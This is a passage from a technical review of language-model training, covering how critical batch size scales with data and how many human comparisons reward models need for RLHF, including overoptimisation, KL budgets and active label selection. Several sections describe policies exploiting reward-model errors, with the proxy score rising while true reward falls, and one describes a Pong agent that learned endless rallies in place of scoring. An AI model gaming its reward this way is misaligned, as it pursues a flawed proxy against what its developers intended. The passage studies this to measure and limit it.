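The most likely causes are two assumptions in the derivation that *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) identifies. First, the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's update. Second, the simplified noise scale assumes equal curvature in every direction, which can make a large difference. Suppose two parameters' per-example gradients each have a variance of 10. One parameter has a curvature of 100 and a gradient of 0.1, and the other has a curvature of 1 and a gradient of 1. The simplified noise scale is 20/1.01, or about 20, while the full version is (1,000 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 505. Language data may well produce such imbalances, because a few words are very common and most are rare.

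### Branched training

Merrill and colleagues avoid both assumptions by testing batch sizes directly. They start several branches from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). Each branch multiplies the batch size by some factor k and the step size by √k, the usual rule for Adam, and trains on 2 billion more tokens. The critical batch size is the largest one whose smoothed loss is at most 0.01 above that of any smaller batch. The method assumes that a branch within this limit after 2 billion tokens will stay within it as training continues.

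In OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the measured critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The simplified noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

Aach and colleagues also found values that were too low for language models, but by much less. They suggest that branched training measures something closer to the largest batch that does not break training. The size of the tolerance, 0.01, supports this. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) quotes a scaling law for language models in general. Under that law, once a model has trained on 168 billion tokens, 2 billion more lower the loss by only about 0.0007, so a branch that made no progress would stay well within the tolerance. Late in a run,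 the test can therefore detect a batch that damages the model, but it can hardly detect one that only wastes data.

Merrill and colleagues used their measurements to plan a training run of the 1-billion-parameter model. The run started with batches of 1,024 documents and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, multiplying the step size by √2 each time. They compared it with two runs that used fixed batch sizes. All three runs trained on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more while the step size fell to zero.

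| Batch size in documents | Updates saved | Training loss before the final phase | Training loss at the end | Loss on correct answers to test questions, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | – | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5962 − 0.0071 = 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

Before the final phase, the run with the growing batch had a loss of 2.5891, which was 0.0071 lower than the run with the large fixed batch. It also finished with the lowest training loss, using 43% fewer updates than the small-batch run, but it did slightly worse than that run on the test questions. Each schedule was run only once, so differences this small may be due to chance, and the saving in updates is much more certain than any gain in quality.

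### The critical batch size grows with the data

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* tied the critical batch size to the loss a model has reached, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted it as a function of the loss alone. Later experiments point to the amount of training data instead. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and varied model size and data separately. With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew only as the 0.087th power of model size, so a model four times as large could use a batch just 13% larger. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, more data raised it substantially. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, quote the resulting law, in which D is the total number of training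 tokens:

critical batch size = 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens

Ten times as much data allows a batch about three times as large. The law gives a critical batch size of 1.6 million tokens for a run on 20 billion tokens and 7.9 million for a run on 600 billion. Bergsma and colleagues found an exponent of 0.462 in their runs, even though they used a different architecture, data set, step-size schedule and definition of critical batch size.

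This law conflicts with the finding of Aach and colleagues that model size hardly affects the critical batch size at equal loss. A larger model reaches a given loss on less data, so the law predicts a smaller critical batch. But if the larger model needs a quarter of the data, its critical batch would be about half as large. That difference could go unnoticed in curves that are only roughly consistent.

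The 2018 formula also implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data, which is false in practice. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million parameters on a fixed amount of text, tuning the weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each update) for each batch size:

| Batch size in sequences | 63 | 252 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 8,064 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
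| Loss on held-out text | 2.579 | 2.563 | 2.592 | 2.733 | 2.891 |

A batch four times too small or too large raises the loss only slightly, but one 16 times too large raises it by 0.17. Schaipp models the loss with separate terms for batch size and number of updates, so making either too small increases the modeled loss. The fitted optimal batch size is 0.667 · D^0.566 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, or about 3.1 million for a run on 600 billion tokens. Schaipp recovered nearly the same law from only two batch sizes per combination of model size and data, using 28% of the training runs.

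Extrapolating such laws is risky. For a run on 20 billion tokens, Schaipp's law gives an optimal batch of 0.45 million tokens, while one derived from work at the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives 1.05 million. For 15 trillion tokens, they give 19 million and 100 million.

For a run on 600 billion tokens, the methods so far give quite different answers because they answer different questions:

| What the developer wants | Method | Batch size in tokens |
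|---|---|---|
| The lowest loss from the data | Schaipp's fitted law | 3.1 million |
| Fewer updates for 20% more data | The law from Zhang and colleagues | 7.9 million |
| The largest batch with no visible harm late in the run | Branched training | 17 million |

### Batch-size ramps in large runs

Since the useful batch size grows during training, many developers increase the batch in stages. *LIBRA* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists three published examples. Llama 3's batch grew from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's grew from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over the first 469 billion tokens of training, and MiniMax-01's doubled three times, from 16 million to 128 million tokens. Developers set these schedules by hand for each model. The scheduler from Fazla and colleagues is one attempt to automate the choice by tracking how far the parameters have moved.

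Ramping up the batch size during training saves data, but the small batches can leave hardware idle. Lyu and colleagues measured both effects while training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to a fixed loss. Training with a constant batch size processed 112,000 tokens per second and needed 51 billion tokens, which took 127 hours. Ramping from 32 to 128 to 512 sequences needed 34 billion tokens but processed only 83,000 per second, so it took 114 hours. Rearranging how the machines shared the work at each stage cut the time to 94 hours, and choosing the batch size and the arrangement together cut it to 81 hours.

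The best batch size also depends on the step-size schedule. Many developers now hold the step size constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the 2018 trade-off does not hold during the constant phase. Small batches reach a high target loss with less data, but large batches need less data once the target is low enough. The higher noise floor of a small batch would produce this pattern. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches a given loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches it with the least data. Both rise as the target loss falls.

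They compared a batch size that rose from 2 to 4, 5 and then 6 million tokens, changing every 125 billion tokens, with a constant 4 million. The rising batch size gave a consistently lower training loss on a Qwen3 model, but both runs kept the step size constant. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a large fixed batch did better than a small one before the step size fell and worse afterwards. A lead at constant step size may therefore come partly from a lower noise floor, which the small batch can also reach once its steps shrink.

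### Signs of a badly chosen batch

A developer can check a batch size by running the early part of training at two sizes and plotting the loss against both examples and updates. McCandlish and colleagues found that when both sizes are well below the critical size, the curves against examples match, so the larger batch saves time and needs almost no extra data. When both are well above it, the curves against updates match, so the smaller batch reaches the same loss with less data. Because the critical size rises during training, a batch that looks too large early on may be right later.

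If the batch is too small, the loss curve flattens early under a constant step size, then drops sharply when the step size falls. In the runs by Merrill and colleagues, the final phase lowered the loss by 0.057 for the small batch and 0.046 for the large one. Sudden spikes in the loss are more often a sign that the step size is too large. Twelve of the language-model runs by Aach and colleagues diverged after such spikes, all at the two largest step sizes.

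The curves are harder to interpret when a run repeats its data. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on many passes over 1 billion tokens. A batch of 64 sequences gave the best held-out loss, 2.977, compared with 3.124 for 512, probably because the noise from smaller batches makes it harder for the model to memorise the text.

Training loss early in the run shows whether a batch is too small or too large. The batch of 512 started with a higher training loss than the batch of 64 because it made fewer updates per pass, while the batch of 16 kept pace with the batch of 64. The late loss curves alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases, because batches of 16 and 512 both ended up with lower training loss and higher held-out loss than batches of 64.

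## How many human comparisons a reward model needs

Reward models usually learn from much less data than a pretraining run, which can draw on trillions of tokens of text, because a person has to make every human comparison. The human data sets in *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models by Alibaba's Qwen team, hold 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The number needed depends on how the developer will use the reward model. Predicting judges' choices between familiar kinds of answers takes fewer comparisons than training a policy (the model that produces the answers) against the reward, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model scores too high.

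### What one comparison reveals

Suppose that judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model compare the same two answers n times. The share of wins gives an estimate of the difference in reward, with a standard error of about

1 / √(n · q · (1 − q))

where q is the probability that the better answer wins. If the answers are equally good, q is ½, and a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons. Large differences are harder to measure. A difference of 3 takes about 2,200 comparisons for the same precision, and a difference of 5 takes about 15,000, since the better answer wins almost every time whether the true difference is 5 or 6.

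A reward model uses what it learns from one pair of answers to score others. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, so only the d weights have to be learned. In a language model, the features could be the numbers computed just before the last layer. The paper proves that with n labels, the typical error in predicted reward differences shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The number of labels needed for an error of ε therefore grows as d/ε². For evenly matched pairs, this number is d times the figure for two answers, so an error of 0.1 with 1,000 features takes about 400,000 comparisons.

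*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) obtains the same 1/ε² for tasks with many steps, though its bound grows as d² instead of d. Its algorithm picks all the pairs before anyone labels them, so that together they cover the feature space. Both bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because comparisons with a near-certain winner give little information about the size of the difference.

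Reward models with billions of parameters learn something useful from far fewer labels than their parameter count would suggest. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is probably because the features of meaningful text usually vary in only a few directions, which makes the effective dimension d small. Their 1/√n rate requires fixed features. If training updates the whole network, their bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data, and they leave open whether a better proof could remove it.

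### Coverage and pessimism

These error rates hold on average over pairs like those in the data. A policy trained on the reward model may favour answers unlike those in the data, and the error on those answers can be much larger. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers and, in effect, two features. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
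|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The data consist of n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. B is worse than C by 1, so it wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the best-fit reward gives the first feature a positive weight, because no other comparison provides information about that weight. The policy then picks A or B and loses at least 1.0 compared with D. More comparisons of A with B don't prevent this, and the average loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

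A pessimistic method scores each answer using the least favourable set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data. One comparison leaves the weight of the first feature almost unknown, so A and B get very low scores. D depends only on the second feature, which the comparisons of A with B measure well. After a few thousand of those comparisons, D's pessimistic score is above C's score of zero, so the policy picks D. With less data it may pick C, which loses only 0.1 in reward.

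No judge ever saw D in this example. The data cover it anyway, because D differs from C in exactly the way A differs from B. The coverage condition makes this precise. Let Σ be the average, over the compared pairs, of the feature difference multiplied by its own transpose, and let φ be the features of the best answer. The condition is that the length of

Σ^(−1/2) · φ

stays bounded. This number multiplies the error of order √(d/n). For D it is close to 1, so the error vanishes as n grows. For B it is √n, which cancels the gain from more data. Given bounded coverage, the pessimistic method loses at most on the order of √(d/n), and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

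The starting model's coverage matters too, because it generates the answers that people compare. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it by a number C, the average ratio between the target policy's probability of an answer and the starting model's, taken over the target's answers. If the target always gives an answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. They show that any method can fall short of the target by at least

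¼ · √C · (typical error of the reward model)

when C is at least 16. With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25.

Nobody can search all plausible weights of a large network, so developers need substitutes for exact pessimism. One option is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree. But ten models trained on the same four-answer data would all make the same mistake about the first feature. Another option is the usual penalty on moving away from the starting model, which Zhu and colleagues see as justified because it keeps the policy among answers that the data cover.

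### When the KL penalty is part of the goal

The KL penalty can also change how many labels a developer needs. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) notes that earlier analyses arrived at about 1/ε² labels with or without the penalty, then derives a better rate. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under the penalty, the plain best-fit reward is enough and the number of labels grows only as 1/ε. Making ε ten times smaller then takes ten times as many labels instead of a hundred times as many.

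The improvement occurs because the penalised objective is flat near its optimum. A small error e in the reward shifts the policy slightly, and the resulting loss is proportional to e². Since e² shrinks as 1/n, so does the loss. Without a penalty, a tiny error can switch the policy entirely from one answer to another.

This guarantee has three limitations. First, the loss ε is measured against the best policy under the same penalty, which may be far from the best answers. Second, the bound grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength τ, it contains the factor (6/τ)·e^(2/τ + 1), which is about 120 for τ = 1 but about 80 billion for τ = 0.1. The number of comparisons actually needed may be far below this upper bound, but the bound is too loose to help plan a run with a weak penalty. Third, the data must contain every pair of answers that the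 starting model might produce, in reasonable proportion. The four-answer example doesn't meet this condition because D never appears, so the two results do not conflict.

### Overoptimisation in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first detailed measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its score, called the gold reward, decided every comparison. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

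As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising but the gold reward peaked and then fell. This decline is called overoptimisation. For best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, the gold reward followed

gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = a/(2b). They fitted the formula on values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

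With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data helped all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. To test whether small data sets simply allow too few updates, Gao and colleagues made four passes over the same comparisons. This did not change the gold reward, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. The reward models needed more information about the judge's preferences, which repeating the same comparisons can't supply.

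The threshold of 2,000 is not a general minimum. Gao and colleagues note that larger models did not cross it much earlier, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their setup. Their advice on data beyond the threshold was only qualitative because a and b did not follow a clean pattern as the data grew.

Studies of prediction accuracy found more regular patterns. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), accuracy on human comparisons of helpfulness rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The fitted formula gives an accuracy of 72% for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would add about 3.5 percentage points, if the formula uses natural logarithms. Accuracy on a summarisation data set did not follow such a simple formula. *WorldPM* extended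 the range to 15 million comparisons from public forums, using models of up to 72 billion parameters, and test loss fell as a power law. Reward models fine-tuned on human data sets of all three sizes tested also did better when they were first trained on the forum data, so cheaper sources can supply part of what a reward model needs.

### A ceiling on the gain from M comparisons

Accuracy on held-out pairs does not measure how much the policy can improve. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much gold reward a policy can gain from M comparisons within a KL budget of K, and how K should grow with M.

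Their model reduces the problem to picking winners from a crowd. There is a large set of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The developer picks M pairs before knowing any rewards or prompts, and gets one label per pair, either exact or with Bradley–Terry noise. The starting policy knows nothing about rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy sees the labels and the prompt, then picks an admissible response. Its average gain over μ satisfies

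gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first half of the proof bounds how far the mean reward can rise within a KL budget of K. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response follows the normal distribution. Shifting the whole distribution upwards raises its mean with the least KL divergence, and a shift of k standard deviations gives a divergence of k²/2. The mean can therefore rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 2σ for a budget of 2 and 4σ for a budget of 8.

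M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, so choosing a response outside this group earns only μ on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses are admissible for a given prompt. Even a policy with access to their exact rewards could do no better than pick the highest, and the highest of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of gaining nothing. This bound holds even when the rewards are known exactly, so noisy labels can't raise it.

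To show that the ceiling has roughly the right height, Aouad and colleagues describe a way to get near it. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, like a round-robin tournament. With 5,000 comparisons, that is a tournament of 100 responses. Exact labels reveal the full ranking. Noisy labels give each response a share of wins, which averages out much of the noise when the tournament is large. The policy then picks the top response from a random group of about e^K admissible ones. For large budgets the gain approaches

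σ · √(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M))))

Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so when data are the limit, the tournament's result is below the ceiling by a factor of about √2. Smaller tournaments do somewhat worse. For example, the best of 100 normal draws averages 2.5σ, while the ceiling for 5,000 comparisons at p = 1 is 4.3σ.

With p = 1, so that every response suits every prompt, the formula gives these values:

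| Comparisons | KL budget at which the two limits meet | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.90σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.45σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.94σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.39σ |

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 27%. The increase is larger when comparisons carry over less well between prompts. At p = 0.01, the ceiling rises from 2.47σ to 3.90σ, or 58%.

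### Why this does not contradict the 1/ε² law

According to estimation theory, a hundred times as many labels cut the error tenfold. In the table, they raise the ceiling by about a quarter. The results differ because the 1/ε² law describes the distance to a fixed target, the best policy for a reward with d weights, while the ceiling describes how high the target itself can be when the supply of possible answers is almost unlimited.

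Suppose a developer has 100 candidate answers to a prompt, and their quality is normally distributed. The best one is 2.5σ above average. More comparisons bring the developer closer to identifying it, at the rate given by estimation theory, but once it is identified, further comparisons of the same answers don't help. To find a better answer, the developer has to consider more candidates. The best of 10,000 is only 3.9σ above average, because very good answers are rare under a normal distribution, so each further gain takes a much larger search.

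The assumptions also differ. Zhu and colleagues assume that a comparison of two answers gives information about the scores of all others that share their features. Aouad and colleagues assume that each answer has its own independent reward, so there are as many unknowns as answers, and a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise between answers, so a developer who wants to fix errors on a known kind of task can expect faster improvement than the table suggests.

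### Testing the square root of a logarithm

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a much larger stand-in judge than in 2022, a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. The proxies trained for one pass on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. In the noisy runs, labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model reversed 33.6% of the judge's exact preferences.

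The proxies were evaluated on 8,192 answers from the chat model to each of 128 new prompts. Each proxy selected the answer it scored highest out of N, for many values of N, and its result was the highest average gold reward at any N. A second method, labelled "reweighting" below, made answers exponentially more likely the higher the proxy scored them, as ideal training under a KL penalty would. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each of three formulas explains when fitted to ten data sizes.

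| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less well. For the smallest proxy, the difference in fit was not statistically significant in any run, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better when the labels were exact, but the noisy 1.7-billion run with reweighting did not distinguish the formulas either.

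The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because both are nearly straight, but they differ more beyond it. If both pass through the same gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, going on to 30 million would add 59% as much gain as the tested range did under √log M, and 74% as much under log M. Under either formula, a developer should expect each tenfold increase in data to add a modest and fairly steady gain.

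### Choosing a KL budget

The ceiling is the lower of two limits, so raising only one eventually stops helping. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the KL budget as log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one lets the policy optimize for errors in the reward model.

This shows how the budget should grow but not how large it should be. Ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 to log(pM), but only half as much to the budget that the tournament construction can use. Huang and colleagues' analysis of best-of-N sampling gives a third figure. Their bound on the shortfall has one term that falls as 1/N, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer, and another that grows as √N times the reward model's error, because more samples also include more overrated answers. The N that balances the two terms grows as the error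 to the power −2/3. If the squared error falls as 1/M, then N grows as the cube root of M, and ten times as many comparisons add about 0.8 to the KL budget. In all three cases, the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The experiment did not test the rule itself, because the fits used the height of each peak, not the KL divergence where it occurred. Best-of-N with 8,192 samples reaches a divergence of only about 8, below the 13.3 that log(1 + 2pM) gives for 300,000 comparisons at p = 1. The value of p is unknown for real data, and p = 1 is very generous. With a budget of 5, the formula at p = 1 implies that comparisons beyond the first 74 are useless, but Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning with fewer than 2,000.

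A KL budget also does not transfer between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same gain, because some of the policy's movement is unrelated to the reward. In their runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. A developer can use fresh human judgements to find the peak for one method and one data size, then raise the budget by one or two units for each tenfold increase in comparisons and check again.

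A different penalty can make the choice easier. Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared change in each answer's probability relative to the starting model and so penalizes large increases much more heavily. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling rose and then fell as the number of samples, N, grew, while the accuracy of their method levelled off instead of falling. Their method still requires tuning the penalty strength.

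### How far the assumptions hold

The square root in the formula comes from assuming that rewards are normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold rewards of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. If rewards have an upper limit, the gain must eventually level off. If the upper tail is exponential instead of normal, the best of m draws grows as log m, which is the formula that the data could not exclude.

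Errors in the reward model can also have heavy tails, so extreme overestimates are not vanishingly rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty may then fail completely, since some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the starting model. With light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty does make the model more useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

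The assumption that responses are independent is harder to defend. In the theory, a policy gains nothing from responses that nobody compared, yet the experiment tested only prompts for which the proxies had no training comparisons. All the measured gain therefore came from generalisation, which the model represents only through the single number p. The larger datasets also had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curve shows the effect of adding prompts but gives little evidence about adding comparisons per prompt. The good fit makes √log M a useful summary of these runs, but it does not confirm the mechanism in the proof.

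The proof also requires pairs chosen in advance. Developers often collect new comparisons on answers from a partly trained model, so later pairs depend on earlier labels. They can also pick the pairs they expect to be most informative. Aouad and colleagues leave open both this case and actual policy training, which is not part of best-of-N sampling or reweighting.

Finally, a simulated judge makes simpler errors than people do. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework of simulated judges, reproduced the strong overoptimisation seen with human labels only after its designers added random label flips and variation between judges. Gao and colleagues, however, observed overoptimisation with a judge that never contradicted itself, so consistent labels do not prevent it. The noisy runs by Aouad and colleagues include random flips, but a length bias that all judges share would become part of the gold reward.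 The formula would then give the limit on how far training can raise a score that already differs from the intended objective.

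## Getting the same result from fewer human labels

The square-root-of-log-M law from Aouad and colleagues applies to comparisons that developers choose in advance. Developers may need fewer comparisons if they choose them during training, when they can see where the reward model is unsure, but reported savings range from none to more than tenfold.

### From scoring every attempt to learning a reward

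Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of short clips instead of having people score every attempt, which reduced the human input by roughly three orders of magnitude.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but no progress past the first level of Qbert |
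| Backflips by a simulated hopping robot | 900 | Consistent backflips after less than an hour of human time |

A person took three to five seconds to make each comparison, so 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25, so Christiano and colleagues saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels much further.

They also tested when to collect labels and which pairs to show. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless rallies. Choosing which pairs to show gave less consistent results. The standard version trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did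 worse than showing random pairs.

### What makes a pair informative

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, give a formula for how much one comparison reveals about the parameters of a reward model. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the information is

q · (1 − q) · g · gᵀ

where q is the probability that the first answer wins and g is the difference between the gradients of the two answers' rewards. As in the standard error for repeated comparisons, the factor q(1 − q) favours close contests.

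A comparison between evenly matched answers still adds little information if g is close to zero, as it is for two paraphrases of the same answer. The direction of g matters too. After a thousand comparisons between long and short answers, another one adds little information about length and none about accuracy. A useful pair is therefore evenly matched but differs in some way the earlier labels have not covered.

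### Updating both models after every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), compared four ways of using labels. Each batch had 64 prompts, with one comparison per prompt.

| Algorithm | Source of the compared answers | When the models change | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | After all labels are in | Random |
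| Periodic RLHF | The latest retrained model | Every 400 batches, retraining from the starting parameters | Random |
| Online RLHF | The current model | After every batch | Random, from 16 answers |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model | After every batch | The most uncertain pair among 16 answers |

The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the human raters. For each pair of answers, it computed the Bradley–Terry probability that one would be preferred to the other, then drew a random choice using that probability. The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other topics, with 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The score was the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer the trained model's answer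 to the starting model's.

Information-directed exploration needs a reward model whose uncertainty can be measured. Asghari and colleagues add 100 small networks, or heads, to the usual one. Each added head combines a fixed random network with a second network that learns from the labels. On familiar kinds of answers, the learned networks come to offset the differences between the random ones, so the heads give similar scores. Those differences remain on unfamiliar answers, so the scores vary more. All the heads share one large language-model backbone, which keeps the increase in parameters well under 5%.

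Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that one answer wins, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair whose predictions vary most. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 50%, the variance is zero because the predictions are identical, and another label would improve them little. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

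The labels update the reward model, which then trains the policy. If the reward model gives answer Y a probability p of beating answer Y′, the signal for making Y more likely is

p − ½ + ε

Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant ε an "affirmative nudge". If p is 0.6 and ε is 0.02, the signal is +0.12 for the better answer and −0.08 for the worse one, instead of +0.10 and −0.10. Without the nudge, online runs improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave a worse final model. The nudge probably works because pushing down a losing answer shifts probability to answers the model has never sampled, some of them bad, and the nudge shifts part of it back.

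### A tenfold saving and a projected thousandfold one

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF using fewer than 20,000 labels, compared with 200,000 for offline RLHF. It did so in about 300 batches, before periodic RLHF would have first retrained its models.

Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of this saving. Online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, and the two algorithms differ in several ways. The online version has the nudge, and it trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, including answers to prompts that no rater sees. The comparison between online RLHF and information-directed exploration comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing pairs, and information-directed exploration did better still.

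Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would match one billion offline labels, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each algorithm, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and extended the curves. One billion labels is 5,000 times the size of the training set. The projection is also very sensitive to the fit. Going from 20,000 labels matching 200,000 to one million matching one billion implies that the offline requirement grows as roughly the 2.2th power of the online one. If the exponent were 1.8, one million labels would match about 230 million, and the gain would be 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison.

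The tenfold result was measured in a simulation. The same simulated rater supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so the win rate measures how well the policy learned that rater's preferences. Like other simulated judges, this rater makes simpler errors than people do.

### Lining up the training gradient with the objective

Feng and colleagues start from a different problem. Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It treats

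r(y) = τ · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

as the model's implicit reward for an answer y, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The trouble is that the gradient of the DPO loss generally points in a different direction from the gradient of the true objective, which is the judges' reward minus the KL penalty.

Suppose two answers differ by Δ in implicit reward and by Δ* in the judges' reward. For the true objective, the pair should count in proportion to the error, Δ* − Δ. DPO compares win probabilities instead of rewards, so for small errors the pair counts as

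q(1 − q) · (Δ* − Δ)

where q is the win probability that the model currently predicts. Pairs with a wide gap count for too little. At Δ = 3 the factor q(1 − q) is 0.045, compared with 0.25 at Δ = 0.

PILAF corrects for this by drawing wide-gap pairs more often. Some pairs are two ordinary answers from the current model. In the others, one answer comes from a version of the model tilted towards high implicit reward, with probabilities proportional to π(y)·e^r(y), and the other from a version tilted the opposite way, proportional to π(y)·e^(−r(y)). With the right mixture, a pair with gap Δ comes up more often than under ordinary sampling by a factor proportional to

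2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)

which is exactly 1/[q(1 − q)]. The two factors cancel, and the gradients line up except for a term of order (Δ* − Δ)². The alignment is therefore best when the implicit reward is already close to the judges' reward.

The practical version simplifies this by using ordinary pairs half the time and tilted pairs the other half, and by applying the tilt one token at a time. Each pair needs as many labels as in ordinary sampling, but generating the answers takes about 1.5 times as much computation.

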